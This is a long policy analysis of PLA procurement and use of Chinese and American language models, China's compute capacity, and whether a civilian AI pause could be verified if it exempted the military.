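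In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province published a notice for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacking and defending computers. The range had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models", and its functions were to include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

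In August 2025, a unit requested a system that could translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A language model does not do the last two jobs well by itself, so a contractor would probably have had to connect DeepSeek's model to other software, and much of the military value might have come from the contractor's work.

IANS describes more notices from the congressional report of November 2026. In October 2024 the military asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for Qwen and DeepSeek, to be used for an "intelligent command information system". In a notice of 2 July, it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist doctors with decisions.

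A request for comments issued in May gives the best evidence of how much the military depends on commercial laboratories. It required four families of models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. Staff would use them to write software and build AI agents. Because the request covers four suppliers, the military could probably manage without any one of them. A pause that stopped Moonshot but exempted Alibaba would do little harm to this project.

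It is hard to say how common such requests are, because McFaul and Bresnick's article gives examples instead of totals, and their full study of language-model purchases was still forthcoming when they wrote it. The dozens of DeepSeek requests that the Jamestown Foundation found date from about six months of 2025. For comparison, the PLA published about 119 award notices a month in 2023 and 2024, or some 700 in six months. Dozens of requests would equal between 3% and 14% of that number.

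The count is only a rough guide, because it covers requests rather than awards and the PLA may have published more requests in 2025. It would also miss any request for a "large model" that did not name one, even if the winning bidder then installed DeepSeek's.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to a military tender

The Anhui notice shows how quickly a commercial release can enter a military requirement. DeepSeek launched DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and the notice came out in March, one to three months later. According to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025), the open model brought the company to prominence. *US warns of China AI, robot threat* quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, telling a hearing that some people had called the January release "an AI Sputnik moment".

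In that time, someone in the unit had to learn about DeepSeek's models, decide they would be useful on a cyber range, write them into the specification and get the notice approved. That is fast for an army whose newspaper had complained about the slow uptake of civilian technology.

The notice marks only the start of a purchase. Companies then had to bid, the unit had to choose one, and the winner had to build, install and test the range. McFaul and Bresnick give no dates for these steps. The unit may also have been planning the range before January and added DeepSeek to its plans at the end, which would take an afternoon. The requirement is for "DeepSeek and other large models", with no mention of R1, so a contractor could have used an older DeepSeek model or added a rival's.

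Nor did the PLA's interest in commercial language models begin with R1, since the request for Zhipu's models came out three months before it.

The congressional report describes a cyber range notice dated 10 July that also specifies DeepSeek and uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The notice could be for a later stage of the Anhui project, a second attempt after a failed tender, or another unit's purchase with text copied from the first. If it was a second attempt, the quick requirement of March 2025 had not produced a working range. Counting the notices as two systems could therefore mean counting one system twice or including one that does not exist.

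If Lantern published a new open-weight model a week before a pause began, PLA units could be asking contractors for it within three months on the Anhui timetable, while every commercial training run in the country was paused. The pause would keep the units from requesting Lantern's next model.

### What military researchers take from American models

Research papers show what PLA engineers do with a model once they have it, which tenders usually do not. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

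Most of the interest is in distillation, in which engineers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model learns part of what the large one can do and runs on much less hardware.

In a 2025 paper, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, described training a model to help with sensitive military source code because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The resulting model could run entirely within military networks.

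Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a model that classifies social media posts. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China.

Both teams took from American laboratories, so their papers show little about what the PLA gets from Chinese ones. They do suggest that military researchers can build useful specialised models without a frontier developer's staff. The model they learn from doesn't have to be new. OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, in March 2023, about two years before the Unit 96941 paper appeared. By then GPT-3.5 was several generations old, but it was evidently still good enough to be worth copying for a job like summarising code.

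Other papers have even less to do with chatbots. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone, which could then analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. A pause on frontier training would not affect either kind of work.

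These are research results, not equipment in service. The maritime operations were simulated, and authors have an incentive to report the tests that went well. Reuters and Cheung chose papers on a theme, so their collection cannot show how common distillation is across PLA research. Military censors presumably keep the most sensitive work out of journals.

### The visits to Zhipu

Only one piece of public evidence points to a frontier laboratory dealing directly with a military intelligence unit. It appears in the report that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 20 November.

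The committees mainly investigated the growing use of Chinese models, rather than what China's military takes from commercial laboratories. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened the inquiry in April, described a study of that use and named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples. The press release for the finished report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), concentrates on American companies. Investigators requested documents from three of these companies, received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, industry and academics.

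None of the report's five main findings is about the PLA. The material on Zhipu is in an annex of at most one page. A separate classified annex may contain more.

According to IANS, the committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed.

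Such a bureau would have good reason to be interested in Zhipu. In their foreword, the two chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that the US standards institute rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released so far.

However, the bureau could download that model like anyone else. Repeated visits suggest it wanted something more, perhaps engineering help or a look at models Zhipu had not yet released. The visits could also have been sales demonstrations, security inspections or talks that came to nothing. "Moderate confidence" that a channel exists seems about right on this evidence, though a channel would not amount to a contract.

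Both chairmen are Republicans who want Washington to extend its restrictions on Chinese models, so they have an interest in finding a link between Zhipu and military hackers. But they kept the visits separate from the purchasing records, and nothing in the report connects the cyber bureau with the office network on which the military wanted Zhipu's models in 2024.

### What each kind of evidence supports

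| Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's award notices, 2023–2024 | Private firms sell AI-related goods to the PLA | Much about frontier laboratories |
| Tenders naming DeepSeek, Qwen and other models | Units want to run commercial models, downloaded or bought through a supplier | Any role for the laboratory |
| Jamestown Foundation's study of PLA procurement | Defence companies win contracts to build military AI tools, and many tenders ask for DeepSeek | Whether DeepSeek took part |
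| Papers and patents that Reuters reviewed | Military researchers train small models themselves, some on American outputs | Use outside research |
| Visits to Zhipu | Possible direct work by a frontier laboratory | What the visitors wanted and got |

The public evidence is strongest for the PLA downloading laboratories' technology or buying it through suppliers, and weakest for laboratories working directly for the PLA. An order that only stopped laboratories from dealing directly with the military would close the least documented of these routes and leave the other two open.

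Both sides would also have more reason to hide direct work than any other kind. A company that wants foreign customers and chips gains nothing by advertising a military contract, and the PLA doesn't need to publish a tender if it already knows which laboratory it wants. The lack of evidence could therefore mean that there is very little direct work, or that a good deal of it is done quietly.

### The police and the Ministry of State Security

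There is less evidence about the security services than about the army. Jamestown Foundation's article covers DeepSeek in both police and military systems, but CSET's datasets contain only documents that the PLA published, and the tenders in the congressional report are also military. The social media classifier from the North University of China would also suit police or censors, but Reuters does not link it to either.

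There is no comparable public evidence on the Ministry of State Security. This absence is a poor guide to how much AI the ministry uses, because the ministry can probably demand a copy of a company's model by law and would then have no reason to publish a tender for one. A rival trying to judge whether a pause had reached China's intelligence services would therefore have almost no purchasing records to use.

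### What public tenders cannot show

Even for the PLA, the public record covers only what the military lets outsiders read. It probably overrepresents office work, medical work and training, and underrepresents the systems that foreign governments fear most. The cyber range is an exception, which shows that the military does not keep all such systems out of the record. In September 2026, after more than three years of published requests, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, still described it as unclear which AI models the PLA uses.

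Public procurement sites would show little classified work, so the tenders could understate or overstate how much the PLA depends on commercial laboratories. They would understate it if the laboratories were building secret systems for the PLA, and overstate it if army institutes were training capable models of their own.

Tenders also give little indication of scale. A request for a DeepSeek system could lead to one server in one office or a tool for an entire command, and counting more tenders would not show which.

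It is even harder to tell whether the systems worked. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article in which Bresnick, McFaul and their CSET colleague Emelia Probasco found that many requests had short deadlines, which suit quick and fairly cheap experiments. They expect some of the systems to fail and think the PLA will learn from the failures. Buying this way, the PLA will issue far more tenders than it gets finished weapons.

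The same researchers point out that the PLA lacks much of the data that military AI needs, including classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of foreign radars. Commercial laboratories cannot supply these, so a model that a contractor builds exactly as a unit requested might still be unable to recognise an American destroyer.

Some other documents would be more informative than another list of requests. A maintenance contract for a DeepSeek system would show that a unit had kept it running, and an order for more user licences would show that its use had spread. The most useful documents for judging the effect of a civilian pause would be requests to replace an installed model with a newer release, because they would show that a unit needed the laboratories' next model and not just the one it already had.

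## Whether frontier work could move into classified programmes

If a civilian pause cut the PLA off from better commercial models, the state could try to train its own with the paused companies' chips, engineers and unfinished models. People who hold the strong version of the view that military research would continue expect the state to try this. The PLA's known chip purchases are far too small for such a project, so unless it has a large cluster that outsiders have not identified, it would have to use machines that others now run.

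### How far sixteen chips would go

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which fall under American export controls, for its work with DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick report that the work was electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% use over a full year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), the sixteen together perform:

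16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory would need about 2,500 years to match that. Finishing the same run in 120 days would take about 120,000 such chips.

A project that aimed only to match other Chinese models could probably use fewer chips. But even a run a tenth as large would need about 12,000 chips for 120 days, 750 times as many as the laboratory requested. The purchase was therefore not for a frontier project, which would need a cluster of commercial size.

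### Other requests for chips

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most were to buy chips outright, but some units wanted to rent. In July 2024 one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. That is equivalent to only about 1,100 cores running for a year, and each core is a small part of a processor.

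WireScreen, an ownership-data company, reviewed about 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that military units sought Nvidia hardware in about 500 of them. The units' work included war games, cyberattacks and simulations of nuclear explosions, and one unit wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the quantities were often small, in many cases a single server with eight chips.

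If all 500 requests succeeded and each brought in one such server, the PLA would have gained 4,000 chips, a thirtieth of the 120,000. These chips would be of different generations and scattered among many units. The true total could be higher or lower, because some requests probably failed and others may have been for more than one server.

John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips. Although Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, its figure is consistent with the arithmetic above. But the figure doesn't refute Costello's claim, because a unit with eight chips can still adapt an open-weight model for cyber operations or weapons research.

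Universities that work for the military buy on a similar scale. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s apiece, a more recent model than the H100. The school wanted them for fine-tuning models and for reinforcement learning, both forms of post-training. The following October, the university's management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* reports that Bloomberg reviewed the records of seven military-linked universities seeking H200s and found no indication that they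 wanted large numbers.

The rental contracts, at about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, also give a rough idea of what a frontier run might cost. At that price, 120,000 chips for 120 days would cost a little under 4 billion yuan, or somewhat less than $600 million. Prices for small contracts may not apply to a whole cluster, but the Chinese state could clearly pay such a bill. It would have more trouble finding that many chips in one place.

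### Who runs China's large clusters

A few Chinese sites are about the right size. Epoch AI estimates their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The largest published estimate, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), is 123,000 for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is almost exactly what the 120-day run requires, and Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 388,000 by late 2027. VNET, a private company, operates the site, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips.

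Huawei owns another large site in the same region. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, Bayin Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) gives 32,000 H100-equivalents for an Alibaba-owned site near Beijing.

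| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Owner or user | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PLA laboratory's request | 16 | PLA | About 2,500 years |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | Alibaba | About 15 months |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | Huawei | About 6 months |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | Possibly ByteDance | About 4 months |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | About 10 days |

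The figure for Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by computing power, comes from Epoch AI. All the times are calculated for a single run that has the whole site and uses 40% of its capacity, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers. Engineers may also struggle to reach 40% on Huawei's chips, so the times for the Chinese sites are probably too short.

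State media report some larger projects. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) says a campus that Envision, a private energy company, opened in August can support a million AI chips. But Cottier and Bye, writing three months later, do not name it among the sites that match Horinger, so much of that capacity may still be empty or unbuilt. The Global Times article also mentions a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt data centre in the same city, Ulanqab.

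The main exception to private ownership is a cluster linked to a state network. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* describes Sugon 8000, a system of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in Zhengzhou, connected to a core node of the National Supercomputing Internet. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that it can train large models as well as run scientific calculations, and that universities, research institutions, companies and individuals will be able to use it. Neither article compares its cards with H100s. If each card were half as fast as an H100, the cluster would equal 50,000 H100s, as many as Lantern has in the running example, and could complete the run in a little under ten months.

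The state would not necessarily have to take a company's cluster to train a frontier model. Sugon 8000 might be enough for a somewhat smaller run, but its other users would lose access for months.

### Whether a pause would free the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute supply at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress puts it at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A frontier run using 120,000 H100-equivalents would therefore occupy a modest share of the total, between 2.6% and 4.4%, for four months.

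The army could not use all of that total, however. About 1 million of the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million are chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. Beijing cannot hand those over to the army, and a classified programme would be unlikely to want to train on hardware that a foreign company controls.

The chips inside China would not necessarily sit idle either. Companies that had to stop frontier training could use the freed chips to serve finished models to more customers. Alibaba's newest system at Ulanqab already powers commercial services for Kimi K3 and one of Alibaba's own Qwen models, according to Global Times' *China’s first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab*. ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, slightly more than the supply. Its author admits that this figure involves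 a good deal of guesswork, but if it is roughly right, the army would have to take chips from paying customers even during a pause.

The state could instead order new chips from Huawei. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so a cluster equal to 120,000 H100s would need about 158,000 of them, or 17% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. Nvidia's spokesperson says China has enough domestic chips for every military purpose, "with millions to spare". This seems exaggerated, since Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips combined by the end of March. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

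The state could therefore assemble enough chips for one large run if the leadership gave it priority. A pause would make this easier, because companies would lose less by giving up chips they could no longer use for training. But the leadership would still have to decide that a secret model was worth more than the commercial services those chips could support.

### How visible a transfer of chips would be

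Outsiders can see large data centres fairly well. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from the cooling equipment on its roofs and inferred from moving fans that some of the buildings were in use. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a new military site of that size, and researchers like Cottier and Bye might too.

It is much harder to see who is using a site. Bayin Ulanqab is probably the largest site in the country, but Epoch AI calls its identification of ByteDance as the user there speculative. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without some view into cloud companies' operations. Financial accounts offer limited help. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant in China's data centres does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies,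 and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

A rival would therefore notice new construction sooner than a change of customer at an existing site. During a pause, it would also have to interpret activity that could be innocent, because a cluster serving chatbots still needs power and cooling. Better evidence would require the kind of access that verification schemes try to provide.

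### Engineers and unfinished models

Chips would be of little use without people who had trained a frontier model before. A large training run can fail in many ways, from faulty hardware to badly chosen settings, and much of the knowledge of how to rescue one is in the heads of the engineers who have done it. The people involved are few compared with the chips, probably some hundreds at a leading laboratory.

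The PLA has its own AI researchers, and the papers Reuters reviewed suggest they are competent at shrinking and adapting models. That experience carries over only partly to a training run on 100,000 chips. A classified programme would want people from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and it could hire them or contract with their employers.

Some movement of researchers into classified programmes might be visible from outside. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers also publish a lot, and foreign colleagues would notice if a well-known group stopped. But a pause would itself reduce the number of papers about new frontier models, so a lack of papers would be weaker evidence of secret work than it was in 1942.

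Models would be the easiest thing to transfer. The PLA can already download the open-weight ones, and the security services could probably use the law to demand unreleased ones. Copying a model requires no new buildings or staff, and satellite imagery would not show it.

An unfinished model could be especially valuable to a classified project. Suppose that Lantern's flagship run needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations and was 80% complete when the pause began. Lantern's 50,000 chips would have taken about 290 days for the whole run, but could finish the rest in 58. A project that started from Lantern's saved copy could complete the run in 120 days with about 24,000 chips, compared with the 120,000 it would need to start from scratch. It would still need a commercial-sized cluster, but more sites in China could provide one of that size.

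The date of a pause would therefore matter. A rival worried that work would continue in secret would have more to fear if the pause began just before several large training runs were due to finish than if it began just after, when the companies had released the results and were starting new runs.

### The restrictions on consumer internet companies

Beijing has previously held back one part of the technology industry while promoting others. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and restricted online gaming by children. Officials promoted semiconductors, AI and advanced manufacturing at the same time.

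Some capital did move the way the government wanted, as venture investors put more money into chip companies in these years and became warier of consumer internet companies. It is much harder to say how much of this the restrictions caused, because American sanctions on Huawei had already created demand for Chinese chips and state funds were investing heavily in chipmakers. The Shanghai stock exchange had also opened a market for technology companies in 2019, which gave investors a way to sell their shares.

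The case that staff moved is weaker. Internet and tutoring companies laid off many people, but English tutors and marketing managers could not fill engineering jobs at chip factories. Programmers had more transferable skills, but many could find work at other private companies, including makers of electric cars or business software.

The precedent therefore lends some support to the idea that money moves over a few years into industries the state favours. It is weak evidence about classified work, because the industries that gained were largely commercial. The strong version is more plausible for an AI pause in one respect. A secret frontier project would need exactly the skills that frontier engineers have, so the state would have more reason to recruit the people it had idled. But Chinese companies could still hire those engineers to improve existing models, build applications or work on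 robots.

### Whether a state-run project already exists

If the state already had a frontier project, work could move into it as soon as a pause began. The clearest public statement against the existence of such a project comes from McFaul and Bresnick, who say that, to their knowledge, companies, not the government, build China's best models.

The PLA's requests are some indirect evidence that no secret model exists, since units that asked for DeepSeek or Qwen presumably had nothing better available. But the requests cannot rule one out, because the owners of a secret model might not share it with a unit that writes medical records.

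Chinese policymakers also seem to have other priorities. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan, the Brookings researcher, said that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about pursuing AGI. But he thinks policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. He attributes this partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. A determined government could relieve that shortage for a single project.

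State-backed laboratories have trained large models before. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. In the same year Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on a large Chinese-language model. Companies have since taken the lead, and they make the models that PLA units request by name. The laboratories' work is still evidence that the state can organise a big training project, and they would be an obvious place to run one.

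State computing centres also continue to acquire foreign hardware. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports on one such centre in Shandong province. Like the PLA's purchases, these acquisitions are not enough to show that a frontier project exists.

Recent official American assessments describe a Chinese military that wants to use AI in many ways. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in November that China was trying to evade export controls to obtain the most advanced chips for its military programme. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the commission linked the chips to weapons, command systems and logistics, and found that Chinese chips still trailed American ones. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military,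 summarised in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, said that China invested during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. That list does not include training a frontier model. The Pentagon also judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities needed for what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare.

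Public assessments may omit what intelligence agencies know. Still, American officials who wanted tighter chip controls would have a strong incentive to publicise a Chinese state project if they had evidence they could release. A state-run frontier project may already exist, but the public evidence does not support this, so the strong version of the argument would have to assume that Beijing would start one after a pause began.

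### What would limit the PLA

Even with a company's cluster, the PLA would struggle to turn a frontier model into military power. CSET's study of Chinese military journals found 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others complained that the PLA kept poor track of its data and that its services had trouble sharing it.

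China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Several authors worried that exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting, and that a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. They also found it hard to combine information from radar, sonar and optical sensors, and thought military standards and testing were inadequate.

These articles are several years old, and CSET cautions that their authors may not have known about the PLA's latest work or been free to discuss it. Only 20 of the 59 were by PLA-affiliated authors. Later work by CSET researchers suggests that the shortage of data, at least, has continued.

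The shortage of combat data would not prevent the PLA from training a frontier model, because such a model learns mostly from text, code and other general material. The shortage would limit what the PLA could do with the model in battle. Weak testing could be a more serious problem for a secret frontier run, because outside experts could not check it. A cyber unit would be less affected than a naval one, because it can test its tools on computer networks without a war.

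The PLA has also lost most of its senior leadership. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim (2026) notes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone by then. Apart from Xi, the only remaining member was Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

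The purge could make a large transfer harder to manage. Someone with authority would have to settle disputes between companies, institutes and military departments over chips and staff, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear may avoid taking responsibility for an expensive project that could fail. Xi could instead give the job to a civilian body or a company, and the purge would then matter less.

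Lim thinks the purge and the PLA's growing interest in AI both arose because Xi does not fully trust his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them. If so, the purge may have given Xi a stronger reason to want a frontier programme even as it weakened the PLA's ability to run one.

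## How rival governments would judge a pause with a military exemption

If Beijing paused AI work at its companies and said nothing about the PLA, foreign governments would have to decide what the silence meant. They would probably see little of any transfer of chips or engineers into secret work, so they would base their judgement partly on how well anyone can monitor AI and partly on how well China had kept earlier promises.

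### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Most weapons are related to some civilian technology, yet governments have agreed to limit many of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to explain why some limits are harder to agree on than others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and "integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

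A state needs less monitoring when it can easily tell military technology from civilian technology. Battleships of the 1920s had large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards built them differently from cargo ships, so the naval powers could check compliance with the Washington treaty without sending inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and outsiders usually cannot tell which it is doing.

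Inspections reveal more when the inspected technology is closely integrated with other military and economic activity. Nuclear plants are separate from most such activity, so their inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their plants. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

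Vaynman and Volpe applied the two properties to 24 weapon technologies and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space weapons: almost no agreements |

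They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They base this forecast on their theory because they had no history of AI negotiations to study.

Military-civil fusion makes military AI harder to distinguish from civilian AI, because one pretraining run can serve both companies and army institutes. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how quickly a state can convert a civilian asset to military use. Disguising or converting a warship takes substantial work, whereas a PLA unit can copy a finished model in hours. Fusion also increases integration by spreading commercial models across many military tasks and encouraging shared facilities, so inspections would reveal more about the military.

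Frontier training is a better candidate for limits than AI as a whole because it needs one of China's few large computing clusters. In that respect it resembles uranium enrichment, although a cluster usually has more uses than an enrichment plant.

A military exemption would remove some of this advantage. Inspectors enforcing a limit that covers every site need to know only how large a training run is, but with an exemption they would also have to know whom the run is for, which is hard to tell with AI. Beijing could say that a suspicious run at Lantern, the hypothetical developer, was permitted work for the PLA, and an inspector might have no way to disprove it. The exemption would therefore make even the civilian part of the pause harder to check.

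For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. The understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described in November is such a rule. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under rules like this, a state can respond to a violation only after the harm is done.

### How much doubt a government will accept

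No inspection system removes all doubt, so governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a 1999 study of the nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, treats this as a political decision. The limits of instruments can be measured, but those measurements don't determine how much of the remaining risk a government should accept. Gallagher found that the assumptions behind American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach.

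Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

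Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. This works, but how useful it is depends on the rock, the quality of the construction and the other traces the work leaves. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's book, argues that the opponents misrepresented the uncertainties and then treated them as a fatal flaw.

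A pause would give politicians the same opening. Suppose American intelligence had photographs of a PLA cluster of 3,000 chips but could not establish its purpose. A president who wanted the agreement could say the cluster was too small to matter, while opponents such as Dodge and Hochberg could cite the same photographs as proof that China was cheating.

### How long a rival would have to respond

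"Too small to matter" could be defined more precisely as small enough that the rival could still respond after discovering the hidden work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that have both paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. The countries are generic but roughly match the United States and China.

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it adopts what the leader has already worked out:

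monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets δ at 10.6%, so the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by diffusion alone. Its progress slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to adopt. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, although it started six months behind.

A joint pause freezes both countries' capabilities, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore starts with more computing power and closes the same gap faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years. In the basic version of the model, this is also how long the leader has to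 discover the breach and restart its own work.

Gan then works out when cheating would pay. Each country's outcome has a value:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

If the other country catches the cheating in time, it resumes AI development, and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Compared with a race, honest cooperation gains a country 1.5 and successful cheating gains it 2.2. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32% (1 − 1.5/2.2).

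Suppose monitoring for a secret project produces an average of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383. Reaching the same chance in less time requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window they can guard at that rate is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

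| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Affordable? (limit 0.0556) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

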